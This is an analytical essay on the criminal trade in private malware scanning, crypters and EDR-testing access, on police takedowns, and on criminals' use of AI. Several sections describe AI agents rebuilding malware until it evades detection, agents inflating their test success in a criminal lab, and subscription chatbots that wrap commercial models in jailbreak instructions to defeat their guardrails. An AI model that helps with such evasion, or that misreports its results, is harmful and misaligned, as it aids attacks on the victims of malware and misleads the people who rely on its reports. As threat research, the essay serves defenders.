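When Scan4You closed, VirusCheckMate was the only major competitor left, since a third service, AVDetect, had gone offline in 2016. Trend Micro expected many of Scan4You's customers to move to VirusCheckMate, but that service's address checks, which Trend Micro could also see, stayed roughly flat in May and June 2017. In its study, Trend Micro concluded that most of the users seemed to have stopped using counter-antivirus services altogether. In a shorter article on the convictions, it said more cautiously that they had stopped using a *public* one.

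Scan4You had always been bigger than VirusCheckMate, so if even a fifth of its address checks had moved there, VirusCheckMate's traffic would have risen by more than a fifth. Instead, that traffic stayed flat in the first weeks. Unless the sampling hid a jump of that size, there was no mass migration of address checks during that time.

That evidence falls well short of showing that most users gave up. Trend Micro had only sampled data, and its graph for VirusCheckMate ends around 10 June, a month after the shutdown. Some customers may have stayed inactive for that month, especially if they suspected that the police had their account details. Others may have used VirusCheckMate to scan files but not to check addresses. Trend Micro would have missed them because it normally received no reports of file scans from either service. VirusCheckMate's warning gave cautious newcomers a good reason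 to use it this way. Trend Micro could also have missed customers who built private scanners, used smaller services or installed a few antivirus products on a spare computer.

Trend Micro reports that Scan4You became more popular after 2013 and that its monthly revenue may have doubled or tripled. But Trend Micro's own graph of address checks, which begins in October 2013, shows use falling until about April 2016 and recovering only in the last year. Both could be true if file scans and resale grew while address checks declined, or if the sampling changed. Because the graph has no scale and Trend Micro gives no other figures for the increase, the 2013 estimate is safer to use.

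That late recovery began in the same year that AVDetect went offline, and some of AVDetect's users may have moved to Scan4You. If they did, it would count against the idea that customers of a closed scanner give up. This is only a possibility, because Trend Micro does not draw the connection or give the month in which AVDetect closed.

The trade survived Scan4You's shutdown in May 2017. Recorded Future was still finding private scan results on criminal forums in early 2018. That September, the Los Angeles Times reported that similar services remained easy to find, and prosecutors said Scan4You had inspired copycats. This evidence doesn't show whether private testing fell overall. Measuring that would require counts of file scans from several services before and after the shutdown, or a way to follow the same malware authors over that period.

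Trend Micro also argued that closing a scanner makes it harder for beginners to enter cybercrime and raises costs for more experienced criminals. The claim about beginners is plausible, because they are the least able to run 100 virtual machines themselves. But a beginner who had been paying 15 cents a scan could easily afford several times that at another service, so the closure would have kept many people out only if it made private scanners scarce or untrustworthy.

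## reFUD.me and AVCheck: testing sold together with disguise

Scan4You's customers learned which antivirus engines recognised a file, but they still had to change the file themselves or pay someone to do it. Security company eSentire's article *Operation Endgame Disrupts AVCheck, Forces Threat Actors to Seek Alternatives* describes how criminals usually disguise malware with a crypter, check the new file on a private scanner, and repeat both steps until few enough engines detect it.

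Crypting seldom hides malware for long. Krebs on Security (2023) wrote that criminals who don't keep crypting their malware will see far more of it flagged, and that those who can't do the work themselves probably need to hire someone. A crypter seller can therefore expect repeat business, and a scanner shows customers when their malware needs crypting again. Even so, most crypting services soon closed because their owners were not very good at crypting.

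Sellers advertise with scan results that can look impressive. Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them* describes a 2023 advertisement in which 18 of 25 engines on one scanner, AVCheck, detected a trojan before crypting and none did afterwards. On a second scanner, the count fell from 11 of 21 to one. These results deserve some suspicion because the seller chooses the scanner, the sample and the day. According to The Hacker News, eSentire found that the developers of another crypter called it fully undetected based on AVCheck results, while several products on VirusTotal detected it. The AVCheck results may still have been genuine, since VirusTotal runs many more engines and shares what it receives.

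Someone who buys an AI jailbreak has less need for a separate scanner, because the model's answer shows at once whether the jailbreak got past the refusals and classifiers. But the answer doesn't show whether the model's developer has flagged the account, so a private test would have to reveal that.

### A one-man business in Essex

Goncalo Esteves, from Colchester in England, sold both disguise and testing on a small scale. His crypters were called Cryptex, and his scanning site, reFUD.me, was one of Scan4You's resellers. According to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*, a month of Cryptex Lite cost $7.99 (then about £5) and a lifetime licence for Cryptex Reborn cost $90 (about £60). Esteves supported customers through a dedicated Skype account and accepted Bitcoin, Amazon vouchers and ordinary money.

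The agency traced £32,000 to Esteves from more than 800 PayPal payments made between 2011 and 2015, or roughly £670 a month over four years. The average payment was a little under £40, so many customers must have bought something more expensive than a month of Cryptex Lite. A senior agency official said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AV Evasion Mastermind Gets Two Years* that Esteves would probably have earned much more in a legitimate security career.

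Accounts disagree about when reFUD.me opened. The Register's *Essex black hat behind Cryptex and reFUD gets two years behind bars* says the site ran from October 2011. Kovacs's *Briton Pleads Guilty to Running Malware Services* dates the site to February 2015 and says the crypter Cryptex went on sale in October 2011. The later date is almost certainly right, and The Register seems to have used Cryptex's release date for reFUD.me. The National Crime Agency's original 2015 statement, which MalwareTips reposted, cites the site's claim of more than 1.2 million scans "since February 2015".

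If the claim is accurate, reFUD.me ran about 125,000 scans a month before police closed it that November. The 1.2 million scans would have cost $180,000 at Scan4You's single-scan price of 15 cents, several times what Esteves is known to have earned, but $360 at the subscription rate of $30 for 100,000. A reseller's terms may have differed, but at anything near the subscription rate Esteves could afford to give scans away. He advertised reFUD.me as a free service, although the site also had paid functions. The free scans would have attracted people whose malware had just failed a test, to whom he could sell his crypter.

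His Bitcoin income is harder to establish, and nobody has published a reliable figure for it. The Register opens its article by saying he made an estimated half a million pounds from Bitcoin, but later attributes that sum to prosecutors' estimate of what his holdings were worth at their height. That value could exceed what customers paid him, because coins he received in 2013 could have multiplied in value. The Register also blames a crash in the price for the holdings being worth only £15,700 when he pleaded guilty in January 2018. Bitcoin had lost only about a third of its value since its peak the month before, so a crash can't explain most of the difference. The prosecutor told the court about numerous transfers out of the wallet that nobody could trace, which probably explain most of it.

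Trend Micro (2015) announced the arrest of Esteves and a woman after a joint investigation with the National Crime Agency. Police took no further action against the woman. Esteves at first insisted that his software had legitimate uses, much as Bondars did, but later admitted two computer misuse offences and one of money laundering. There was strong evidence of what he knew about his customers' intentions. Prosecutors said he had discussed with customers how to use the software for criminal purposes. He had also sold a remote-access trojan to a man who wanted to spy on an ex-girlfriend, after suggesting that the man do something nice for her instead. The judge sentenced him to two years.

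### Arresting the customers

German police also targeted buyers. Operation Neuland began on 5 April 2016 with raids on the suspected operators of a counter-antivirus service and a crypter, and on the German customers of both. SecurityWeek's *Anti-Detection Tool Users Targeted in International Police Operation* reports that police arrested a 22-year-old in that phase. From 5 to 9 June 2017, police in Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom targeted customers abroad. Help Net Security's *International operation targets customers of counter anti-virus and crypter services* reports that they searched 20 houses, arrested six people and interviewed 36 others.

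Investigators probably found these people in records from the first phase, and the 14 months between the phases suggest that this work is slow. It also reaches few customers. When Romanian police arrested two men over crypting services, Toulas reported in *Romanian Police Arrested Two Malware Service Operators* that about 1,560 criminals had used two of the crypters, CyberSeal and DataProtector. If the services in the German case had about as many customers, 42 arrests and interviews would cover less than 3% of them. Customers who heard about the raids may still have overestimated their own risk, which would have suited the police.

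### AVCheck and its crypting sites

AVCheck was far larger than reFUD.me and ran for more than a decade. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. It checked files against 26 antivirus engines, and web domains and internet addresses against 22 engines and blocklists. According to a description relayed by Uren (2025) in *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*, the operators kept files private by running the engines in isolated cloud environments, so the engines could not report back to their vendors.

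Customers could buy the disguise from related sites, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. In 2023, Krebs on Security described Cryptor.biz as an exception in a trade where many services failed. It also reported that the sellers of RedLine, a popular program for stealing personal data, recommended Cryptor.biz to their customers.

The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* draws on the court filings behind the seizure. The FBI linked Cryptor.biz to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations in 29 field offices, about half of the FBI's offices. Someone directly involved in developing Ryuk's malware also had accounts at several counter-antivirus and crypting services. A customer like that would not have to look for a replacement when one of them closed.

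Investigators bought services from the sites undercover and confirmed that the services were designed for cybercrime, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). This evidence helps prosecutors answer the lawful-use defence that Bondars and Esteves both raised.

On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized the four web domains and the server behind them. They also captured AVCheck's database, which contained identifying information about customers who had paid to hide their files from antivirus companies. Arghire's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* reports that email addresses and other data in it tied use of the service to known ransomware groups. Dutch police also built a fake login page that showed users a warning.

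The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in May 2024 against services that malware gangs depend on. Dutch police said suspects in the campaign had commonly used services like AVCheck. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* counted the AVCheck seizure as the fourth major action against malware operations in a week. If a gang can quickly replace a lost scanner, targeting several suppliers together makes sense, because the gang may not be able to replace its scanner, malware and source of stolen passwords all at once.

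Dutch police did not arrest the suspected operator until January 2026, at Schiphol Airport, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* and Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). The 33-year-old Dutchman had moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure, according to SC Media.

### Crypting after AVCheck

Rival scanners were already operating when AVCheck closed. One had advertised on a hacking forum on 14 May, 13 days before the seizure. eSentire later listed five that criminals were using as alternatives. It did not measure how many people switched or how many files they scanned, so its list does not show how much of AVCheck's business these scanners absorbed.

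For its study of the market in 2026, Recorded Future examined 24 sellers who had advertised crypting within the previous year. It found that they competed on price, reputation and how quickly they would replace a disguise that had stopped working. The sellers still backed their claims with private scan results, most often from one of the scanners eSentire had listed. There is no comparable count from before the seizure, so the figure doesn't show whether the number of sellers has risen or fallen.

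Advertised prices vary enormously:

| Crypter or seller | Period | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptex Lite | 2011–2015 | $7.99 a month |
| Cryptex Reborn | by 2015 | $90 for life |
| Crypting services generally | 2025 | $15 to $1,000 |
| The crypter that eSentire compared with VirusTotal | 2025 | $159 for three months, $799 for life |
| A seller active since 2011 | 2026 | $500 a week |

The table compares different products for different buyers, and Cryptex was cheap even for its time, so the last row is weak evidence that takedowns or better antivirus products had made disguise scarce. The $500 a week includes freshly disguised copies, delivered automatically for as long as the customer pays. Recorded Future says that cost and reputation checks often restrict crypting services to established criminals.

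Its estimates of income are also hard to interpret. It puts the proceeds of the $500-a-week seller at about $83,000 over 15 years, which is equivalent to about 11 weekly subscriptions a year. That is too little to live on, so either the estimate misses most of the payments or the seller had other work. A second seller took about $3.6 million in five years, but also sold a remote-access trojan. One of that seller's customers complained of paying $6,119 for a month of both products and then waiting three weeks for access.

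*'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Europol and national police forces continued the campaign in June 2026, acting against three more malware services, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. Uren notes that police had already targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot, two of the malware operations they acted against in May 2025, a year earlier.

### How long a seizure lasts

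Researchers have measured the effect of police seizures much better in another criminal trade, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to young people with little technical skill who want, for example, to knock an opponent out of an online game.

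In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the booters was back among the world's million most popular sites three days later. Its new domain had been registered in June but not used until the seizure. The researchers' old login details still worked, so the operator had kept the customer accounts.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a bigger campaign. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. All 11 returned, typically in less than two days.

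The number of attacks matters more than the number of websites, and the researchers had four separate counts of attacks. Two came from networks of decoy machines that attackers try to misuse, one from a network-security company's alerts, and one from booters' self-reported totals. The last column of the table converts the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models, which allow for trends and seasons, into percentages with 95% confidence intervals.

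| Source of the weekly count | Before December 2022 seizures | After | Modelled fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopscotch decoy network | about 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| AmpPot decoy network | about 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| NETSCOUT alerts, attack type typical of booters | about 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own totals | about 55 million | 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

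All four sources show a fall, but its size is very uncertain. Vu and colleagues put it at 20–40%, lasting about six weeks at most. The seizures of May 2023 had no statistically significant effect on any of the four counts. Even the first fall may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable seizure. The researchers had earlier helped the police monitor and rank the booters, so if anything they had reason to hope for a larger effect.

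The number of attacks recovered, although the revived sites did not. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to smaller new booters. Two large booters, which accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks, had also survived both rounds. Judging the campaign by how many seized sites stayed closed would therefore have greatly overstated its success. The same caution applies to AVCheck, where the evidence of success so far is one closed service and one arrest.

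Six weeks is only a rough guide to the scanner trade. A booter that loses its domain can buy another and keep using the same equipment. AVCheck lost its server and customer records as well as its domain, and rebuilding a scanner takes the kind of tedious work that Scan4You required, so AVCheck was less likely to return within days. But its customers could switch to competitors that were already running, and a ransomware developer with several accounts could presumably have resumed testing the same afternoon.

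The need for trust could make the effect last longer. A malware author who picks a scanner run by the police hands over unreleased work, while someone who picks a bad booter loses only a few dollars. That may be one reason VirusCheckMate's use stayed flat after Scan4You closed. British police tried to create similar distrust among booter customers by running fake booters. These attracted about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after about a week. Forum users became more worried about arrest, and some operators quit, including one who offered their site's source code for sale.

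The longest effect that Vu and colleagues describe came from advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. AVCheck's fake login page gave a similar warning to people who were less likely to need it, since many booter customers wrongly believed the attacks were legal and few ransomware developers can have thought the same about their own work.

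*Taking Down Booters*, a *Light Blue Touchpaper* post by the Cambridge researchers behind the study, argues for repeated waves of seizures to keep the market unstable. Repeated seizures have a better chance against scanners than the weak second wave against booters suggests, because a new scanner costs more to build than a new booter domain. To find out, antivirus companies could compare how much new malware their products missed on customers' computers in the weeks before and after 27 May 2025. A shortage of private testing should have reduced the amount they missed, and the length of any reduction could be compared with the six weeks.

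## Testing against security products that report back

AVCheck kept its customers' files private by isolating antivirus engines from their vendors. This also made its results less reliable, because vendors had moved much of the decision about a file to their own servers. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) had proposed running antivirus as a network service instead of on each user's computer. By 2017, Microsoft was combining local and cloud checks, which blocked most new malware the first time it appeared, according to its *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017).

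Anyone testing malware against a security product that reports back has to choose between an accurate result and a private one. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, the feature that analyses unfamiliar files in the cloud works only if the computer submits samples automatically. A malware author who turns submission off keeps the file secret, but Microsoft then has only a description of the file to judge, so the author doesn't learn what the full analysis would have found.

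Vendors also came to rely more on how programs behave. A crypter changes how a file looks, but password-stealing malware still has to steal passwords once it runs, which is harder to disguise.

### What an offline test misses

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) indicates roughly how much of a product's protection is missing when its scanner is offline. In March 2026 this independent laboratory tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples. It scanned the samples with each product offline and then online, and used an internet-connected computer to run any samples the product had missed.

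| Stage | Average share stopped | Samples missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanned offline | 91.2% | 880 |
| Scanned online | 96.8% | 320 |
| Run online | 99.79% | 21 |

The average product therefore stopped about 98% of the samples it had missed offline. The gap between offline and online detection varied a lot by product. ESET's detection rate rose only from 96.4% to 96.7% when it went online, while Panda's rose from 56.1% to 88.2%. An attacker who tested offline would have learned a good deal about ESET's scanning but much less about Panda's.

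Newly written malware would probably evade detection more often than these samples. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February, so vendors had about a month to find them before the test. The final stage also combines cloud checks with behavioural checks on the computer, and an attacker with an isolated machine could test against some of those behavioural checks. Still, AV-Comparatives argues that keeping part of the technology in the cloud stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new detection rules.

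### The trade in access to EDR products

EDR is even harder to test in private because it is designed to record what happens on a computer and report it. Criminals also have trouble buying it. Anyone can get a consumer antivirus product, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that vendors of enterprise security products try to prevent sales to illegitimate users.

*Top Tier Target*, published in 2025 by the EDR vendor SentinelOne, describes an underground market in access to EDR products. Sellers advertise on established crime forums, and Telegram bots automate some of the trade. Some attackers use passwords stolen from legitimate customers. Others offer employees bribes of $20,000 or more for their help.

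Some sellers offer what SentinelOne calls "EDR Testing-as-a-Service", which lets customers try malware against several companies' products. This is the closest successor to the counter-antivirus service, but there is little public evidence for it. SentinelOne calls the test environments "semi-private" and says they remove the threat of exposure, but doesn't explain how the operators stop the products from reporting. It adds that customers may not get the full product, so a good result could mislead them. SentinelOne gives no prices or customer numbers, and its only example is a forum post about a *proposed* service. There is clearly demand for such testing, but nobody has shown a business close to the size of Scan4You.

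Better-organised gangs run their own tests. Leaked material from the ransomware group Black Basta showed its members testing against products from at least four companies before launching attacks. Another ransomware group, Nitrogen, buys official licences by impersonating real businesses with lookalike web domains and email addresses. It usually buys from small resellers that do little to check who their customers are.

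A licence or a stolen login may not work for long. SentinelOne looks for unusual use of its management consoles and revokes any unauthorised access it finds, which cuts leaked copies off from the rest of the platform. Someone selling EDR tests would therefore have to keep replacing accounts, which Scan4You's operators did not have to do when they installed ordinary antivirus products.

### Test machines that the vendor could see

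Palo Alto Networks' *TA Phone Home* (2024) describes an attacker whose test exposed far more than a piece of malware. The attacker had bought access to the network of one of the company's clients from a broker, then tried to extort the client. While investigating, the company's Unit 42 team found two computers involved in the attack that the client did not recognise. Both ran old versions of Palo Alto Networks' own EDR product, which the attacker had installed to test a tool for bypassing such products.

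*TA Phone Home* (Thomas et al., 2025), a conference paper on the case, confirms that the attacker's machines were connected to the client's EDR platform. Investigators used this connection to see inside the machines. They recovered copies of the tool, videos demonstrating it against several vendors' products, a list of computers with login details, and some of the attacker's browsing history. The attempt to get past the EDR product failed.

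The investigators also used the files to find a suspect. A seller on crime forums had distributed identical videos, one of which showed part of a name on screen. A business form on the same machine named a small company in Kazakhstan, and the investigators found an employee there with a matching name. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that this person was one of the people behind the seller's account. It could not establish who carried out the extortion attempt, because several people might have shared the machine.

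In June 2026, Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reported a similar mistake. An unfamiliar computer had registered in a customer's account and raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder. Through those files, Sophos found a private lab with one virtual machine for Sophos' EDR product, another for CrowdStrike's, and a third with no EDR for comparison. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data theft operations.

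An attacker can even give a security vendor access to their own computer. In 2025, one saw an advertisement for Huntress, another security company, and started a free trial on the computer they worked from. Techzine reports that Huntress removed its software after 84 minutes but could still map activity on the machine from May to July. This attacker may have wanted protection more than a test. Huntress could presumably reconstruct an honest customer's activity in the same way, and the case made some security professionals uneasy. In SC Media's *Huntress faces backlash over attacker tracking*, the head of another security company questioned whether private firms should be allowed to monitor people like this.

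The published cases don't show how often vendors can see such tests. Vendors can't report tests that careful attackers keep private, and they have reasons to keep quiet about the ones they can see. Trend Micro, for example, kept quiet while it collected Scan4You's leaked address checks.

### GTG-20006

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how a Russian espionage actor, which it calls GTG-20006, automated the cycle of detection and disguise. Anthropic says the evidence fits public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

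The actor used AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the actor's malware. When one had, the agents repeatedly modified and rebuilt the malware until it was undetected and ready for live operations. People chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions when needed, but they didn't have to direct each rebuild.

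Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". A new detection used to force attackers to spend time and skill on a replacement. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

A simple model shows when this would matter. Suppose a vendor takes time T to detect each new version of the malware, and the attacker then takes time R to notice and replace it. The malware works for T / (T + R) of the time. Five days is a reasonable figure for a slow replacement. Shields (2025), writing for Google's threat intelligence group, reported that another Russian state group, COLDRIVER, was using new malware five days after its old malware was publicly exposed. COLDRIVER may have started developing the replacement much earlier, so its real R could have been longer. The other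 times in the table are illustrative.

| Vendor's time to detect | Attacker's time to replace | Share of time the malware works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days | 5 days | 50% |
| 5 days | 1 hour | 99% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 2% |

Automation makes the malware work almost all the time against a vendor that needs days to respond. Even malware replaced every hour seldom works if the vendor's servers can recognise a new version within a minute. The model also assumes that every rebuild gets past every detection the vendor already has. That is plausible for signatures based on the file's contents, and Anthropic limits part of its argument to such "static detections". It is much less plausible for detection based on what the malware does.

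Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published in July 2026, covers a campaign that Anthropic connects to the same actor, and it supports both halves of this distinction. Microsoft saw the group "rapidly iterating" on its main malware, and found code comments in another program that referred to Microsoft's own detection signatures. But Microsoft lists behavioural alerts that apply to the campaign, including some for browser password theft. It doesn't report how often those alerts stopped an attack, or whether they worked on the latest versions.

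Anthropic's account also describes malware designed to stop victims' computers from receiving new signatures. This feature would have been of little use if the actor's agents could always replace a detected version in time, so I doubt that they reliably did.

Anthropic does not report the figures that would settle the question: how long a rebuild took, how many versions the agents produced, what share of them got past the security products on victims' computers, and how long those versions kept getting past them.

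### Whether automation replaces the paid test

In every round, the agents needed a result showing whether a security product had detected the malware, and Anthropic doesn't specify where they got it. If it came from victims' computers, the test wasn't private, because a security product had already caught the malware by the time the agents received the result. If the group ran its own lab, it needed copies of the products and risked the kind of exposure that Unit 42 and Sophos described. The agents could also have used a private scanner, in which case automation would have given private scanning services another customer.

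AI can clearly replace labour. In the lab that Sophos found, AI agents deployed virtual machines, ran tests and wrote documentation, which is much of the tedious work that Scan4You's customers had paid to avoid. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. The project produced nearly 80 modules meant to evade EDR products.

It is less clear how well they worked. The agents at first reported a high failure rate and later claimed almost universal success, but Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support the claim. People still reviewed the work at each step, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*. An attacker who can't trust the agents' test reports has a good reason to pay for independent testing.

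Automation could even make private testing more valuable. An agent can run hundreds of rounds where a person would make ten changes by hand, but the extra rounds help an attacker little if each one raises the risk of discovery.

Attackers can still do some research in private. Anthropic describes another group, GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to look for flaws in a major security product. They found several previously unknown ones and confirmed them in their own lab. Moving decisions to the cloud doesn't prevent this, because the product still needs software on the customer's computer to collect the evidence. An attacker with a copy can study that software for as long as they like.

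Using a commercial AI model also exposes attackers to monitoring by the model's provider. GTG-20006 may have hidden its tests from antivirus vendors, but it did the rebuilding through Claude, where Anthropic found and disrupted it. Monitoring of AI accounts has its own weaknesses, and attackers could avoid it by using an open-weight model, if it were capable enough for the work.

GTG-20006 is also a poor guide to what ordinary criminals will do. A state espionage group can afford its own lab, as the richer criminal gangs could in Scan4You's time. Such a group was never the typical customer of a 15-cent scanner. Paid testing still existed among criminals in 2026, when Recorded Future found crypter sellers advertising with private scan results.

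Prices would be better evidence than individual cases. Crypter sellers charge mainly for modifying malware, which AI agents can increasingly do, while EDR testers also charge for access to products that vendors try to keep from them. If AI replaces the labour but not the access, crypting should get cheaper while EDR tests stay expensive. If both prices fall, attackers have probably found a way to get the vendors' verdicts without being seen. Nobody has published a series of EDR test prices that could show which is happening.

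## Criminal chatbot subscriptions, from WormGPT to Kriminal

GTG-20006's operators had the skill to run their own AI agents. Less skilled criminals can rent a chatbot from a seller who promises it will never refuse a request. Sellers have offered these subscriptions since 2023, and the chatbots have usually turned out to be existing models under a new name.

WormGPT made criminal chatbot subscriptions famous. Accounts of its launch vary from March to July 2023. It ran on an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. The service closed soon after Brian Krebs identified its creator. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by the security company Rapid7, dates the closure to August 2023. Other sellers have used the name since.

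### The market in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of this trade in *Malla*. They used 145 search terms related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings, about 0.2%, offered a malicious AI service. These advertised 14 services, and one vendor had posted 11 of the 25.

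The study's total of 212 also includes 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where people can publish chatbots built on other companies' models. All 212 relied on a few underlying models, eight of which the researchers identified.

Prices ran up to $199 a month. The researchers paid for ten services, and three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, sent nothing.

Lin and colleagues found two WormGPT cryptocurrency addresses that had received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They put this at nearly $16,000 a month, about what Trend Micro estimated for Scan4You in 2013. But the total doesn't show whether customers received what they paid for. Other buyers complained on forums that they had paid for WormGPT and got no access, and the last payments came after the month in which Rapid7 says the service closed.

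By March 2024, only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained still worked. Two had lost their websites. The other three stopped working because OpenAI had made an ordinary product decision to retire the old models they ran on.

### Wrappers

Running a criminal chatbot takes much less work than running Scan4You's 100 virtual machines. The most common kind is a wrapper around a commercial model. The customer types a request into the seller's website, and the seller's server adds fixed instructions containing the jailbreak and sends everything to the model through the developer's API. The answer comes back the same way, and the developer bills the seller's account. The seller needs a website, a way to take payment and a jailbreak that still works.

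The jailbreak is the part of a criminal chatbot that stops working. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), an academic study of crime forums, found growing frustration since late 2024 that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually worked for only a week or a few days. *Weaponized AI*, a white paper from the security company Group-IB, lists a set of jailbreak instructions at $30, the same as the cheapest monthly subscription to an unrestricted chatbot. A buyer whose instructions failed every week would spend about $120 a month on new ones, so the subscription is a better deal if the seller replaces the jailbreak each time it fails. Crypter sellers also get repeat business because their product stops working and has to be replaced.

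Xanthorox was one of the more expensive chatbots. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and charged $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with extra support. The developer claimed to have built the models and to run them on private servers, so that no outside company would see what customers asked. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the service for Trend Micro and found that it wrote working malicious code on request and that its standing instructions told the model to disregard its restrictions. A developer who had trained a model without restrictions would have had no reason to include that instruction.

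When the researchers asked, the chatbot repeatedly identified itself as Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been breaking its rules by accessing its models. Customers who had paid for privacy were sending at least some of their requests to Google, much as Scan4You's customers had unknowingly sent web addresses to Trend Micro.

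Depending on Google also seems to have limited the product. Xanthorox could not browse the internet and had no information about fairly recent security flaws, and its developer threatened to ban anyone who used it to build phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues suggest that a wrapper's operator has to restrict customers this way because more explicit requests make the model's owner more likely to notice. Rapid7 still listed Xanthorox among the market's main tools in June 2026, so Google's discovery apparently did not end it.

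Kriminal is cheaper and easier to find. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an August 2026 analysis by the security company ThreatDown, describes a site on the open web with a free tier and four paid ones, from $12.99 to $99 a month. The code that the site sends to every visitor's browser lists xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats, although the operators told criminals that Kriminal was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The Grok entry is next to a link to the page where the operators top up their xAI account. The code also lists models from Mistral and Meta for specialised tasks, and Anthropic's Claude for long documents.

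SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the evidence linking Kriminal to Grok is better than the evidence linking it to Claude. The code connects Kriminal to both, but the chatbot also identified itself as Grok when ThreatDown asked. The code doesn't show how the operators got access to Claude. Even for Grok, the evidence conflicts on the version, since the code lists Grok 3 models and the chatbot said it was Grok 4.

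Kriminal advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages on its site. Nobody has verified these numbers, but even if they are true, this doesn't look like a service that thousands of criminals rely on. They average about eight messages per user, while the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month. At Kriminal's single-message price of ten cents, all 18,400 messages would have cost $1,840, though income could have been higher because subscribers pay whether or not they use their allowance.

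Even less is known about other new brands. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix found MessiahGPT advertised on a crime forum but could not verify it independently. According to Paubox, MessiahGPT's cheapest plan costs $8 a month after 50 free queries. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware. The company's concern in *Devil’s advocate?* is that such a service lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime.

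| Service | Advertised price | Model behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT, 2023 | €109 a month | An open model from EleutherAI |
| Two later services called WormGPT, 2024–2025 | Typically €60–100 a month | Mistral's Mixtral; xAI's Grok |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | $300 a month | Google's Gemini, at least in part |
| Kriminal, 2026 | $12.99–99 a month | Mainly Grok |
| MessiahGPT, 2026 | From $8 a month | Unknown |

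### Many brands, few suppliers

The scanner trade had a similar structure, with several resellers relying on Scan4You. Scan4You was a willing supplier, so police could cut off the resellers by arresting its operators. The chatbot sellers rely on legitimate companies whose guardrails they are trying to defeat. Police won't seize xAI to stop them, but xAI, unlike Scan4You's operators, has good reason to close a criminal wrapper's account.

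ThreatDown argues that this structure makes Kriminal hard to shut down, because its hosting company, payment processor and AI suppliers each see only their own part of the business, so closing it would take a dozen separate complaints. The argument is convincing about the payment processor, which sees payments but doesn't know what they bought, but less convincing about the main model's supplier, which receives the jailbreak with every request.

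Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, the security company that traced the two later WormGPTs, told The Record that xAI could in theory identify such instructions and revoke the sellers' access, but he expected a cat-and-mouse game. The repeated block of text could serve as a signature, but the seller can change it.

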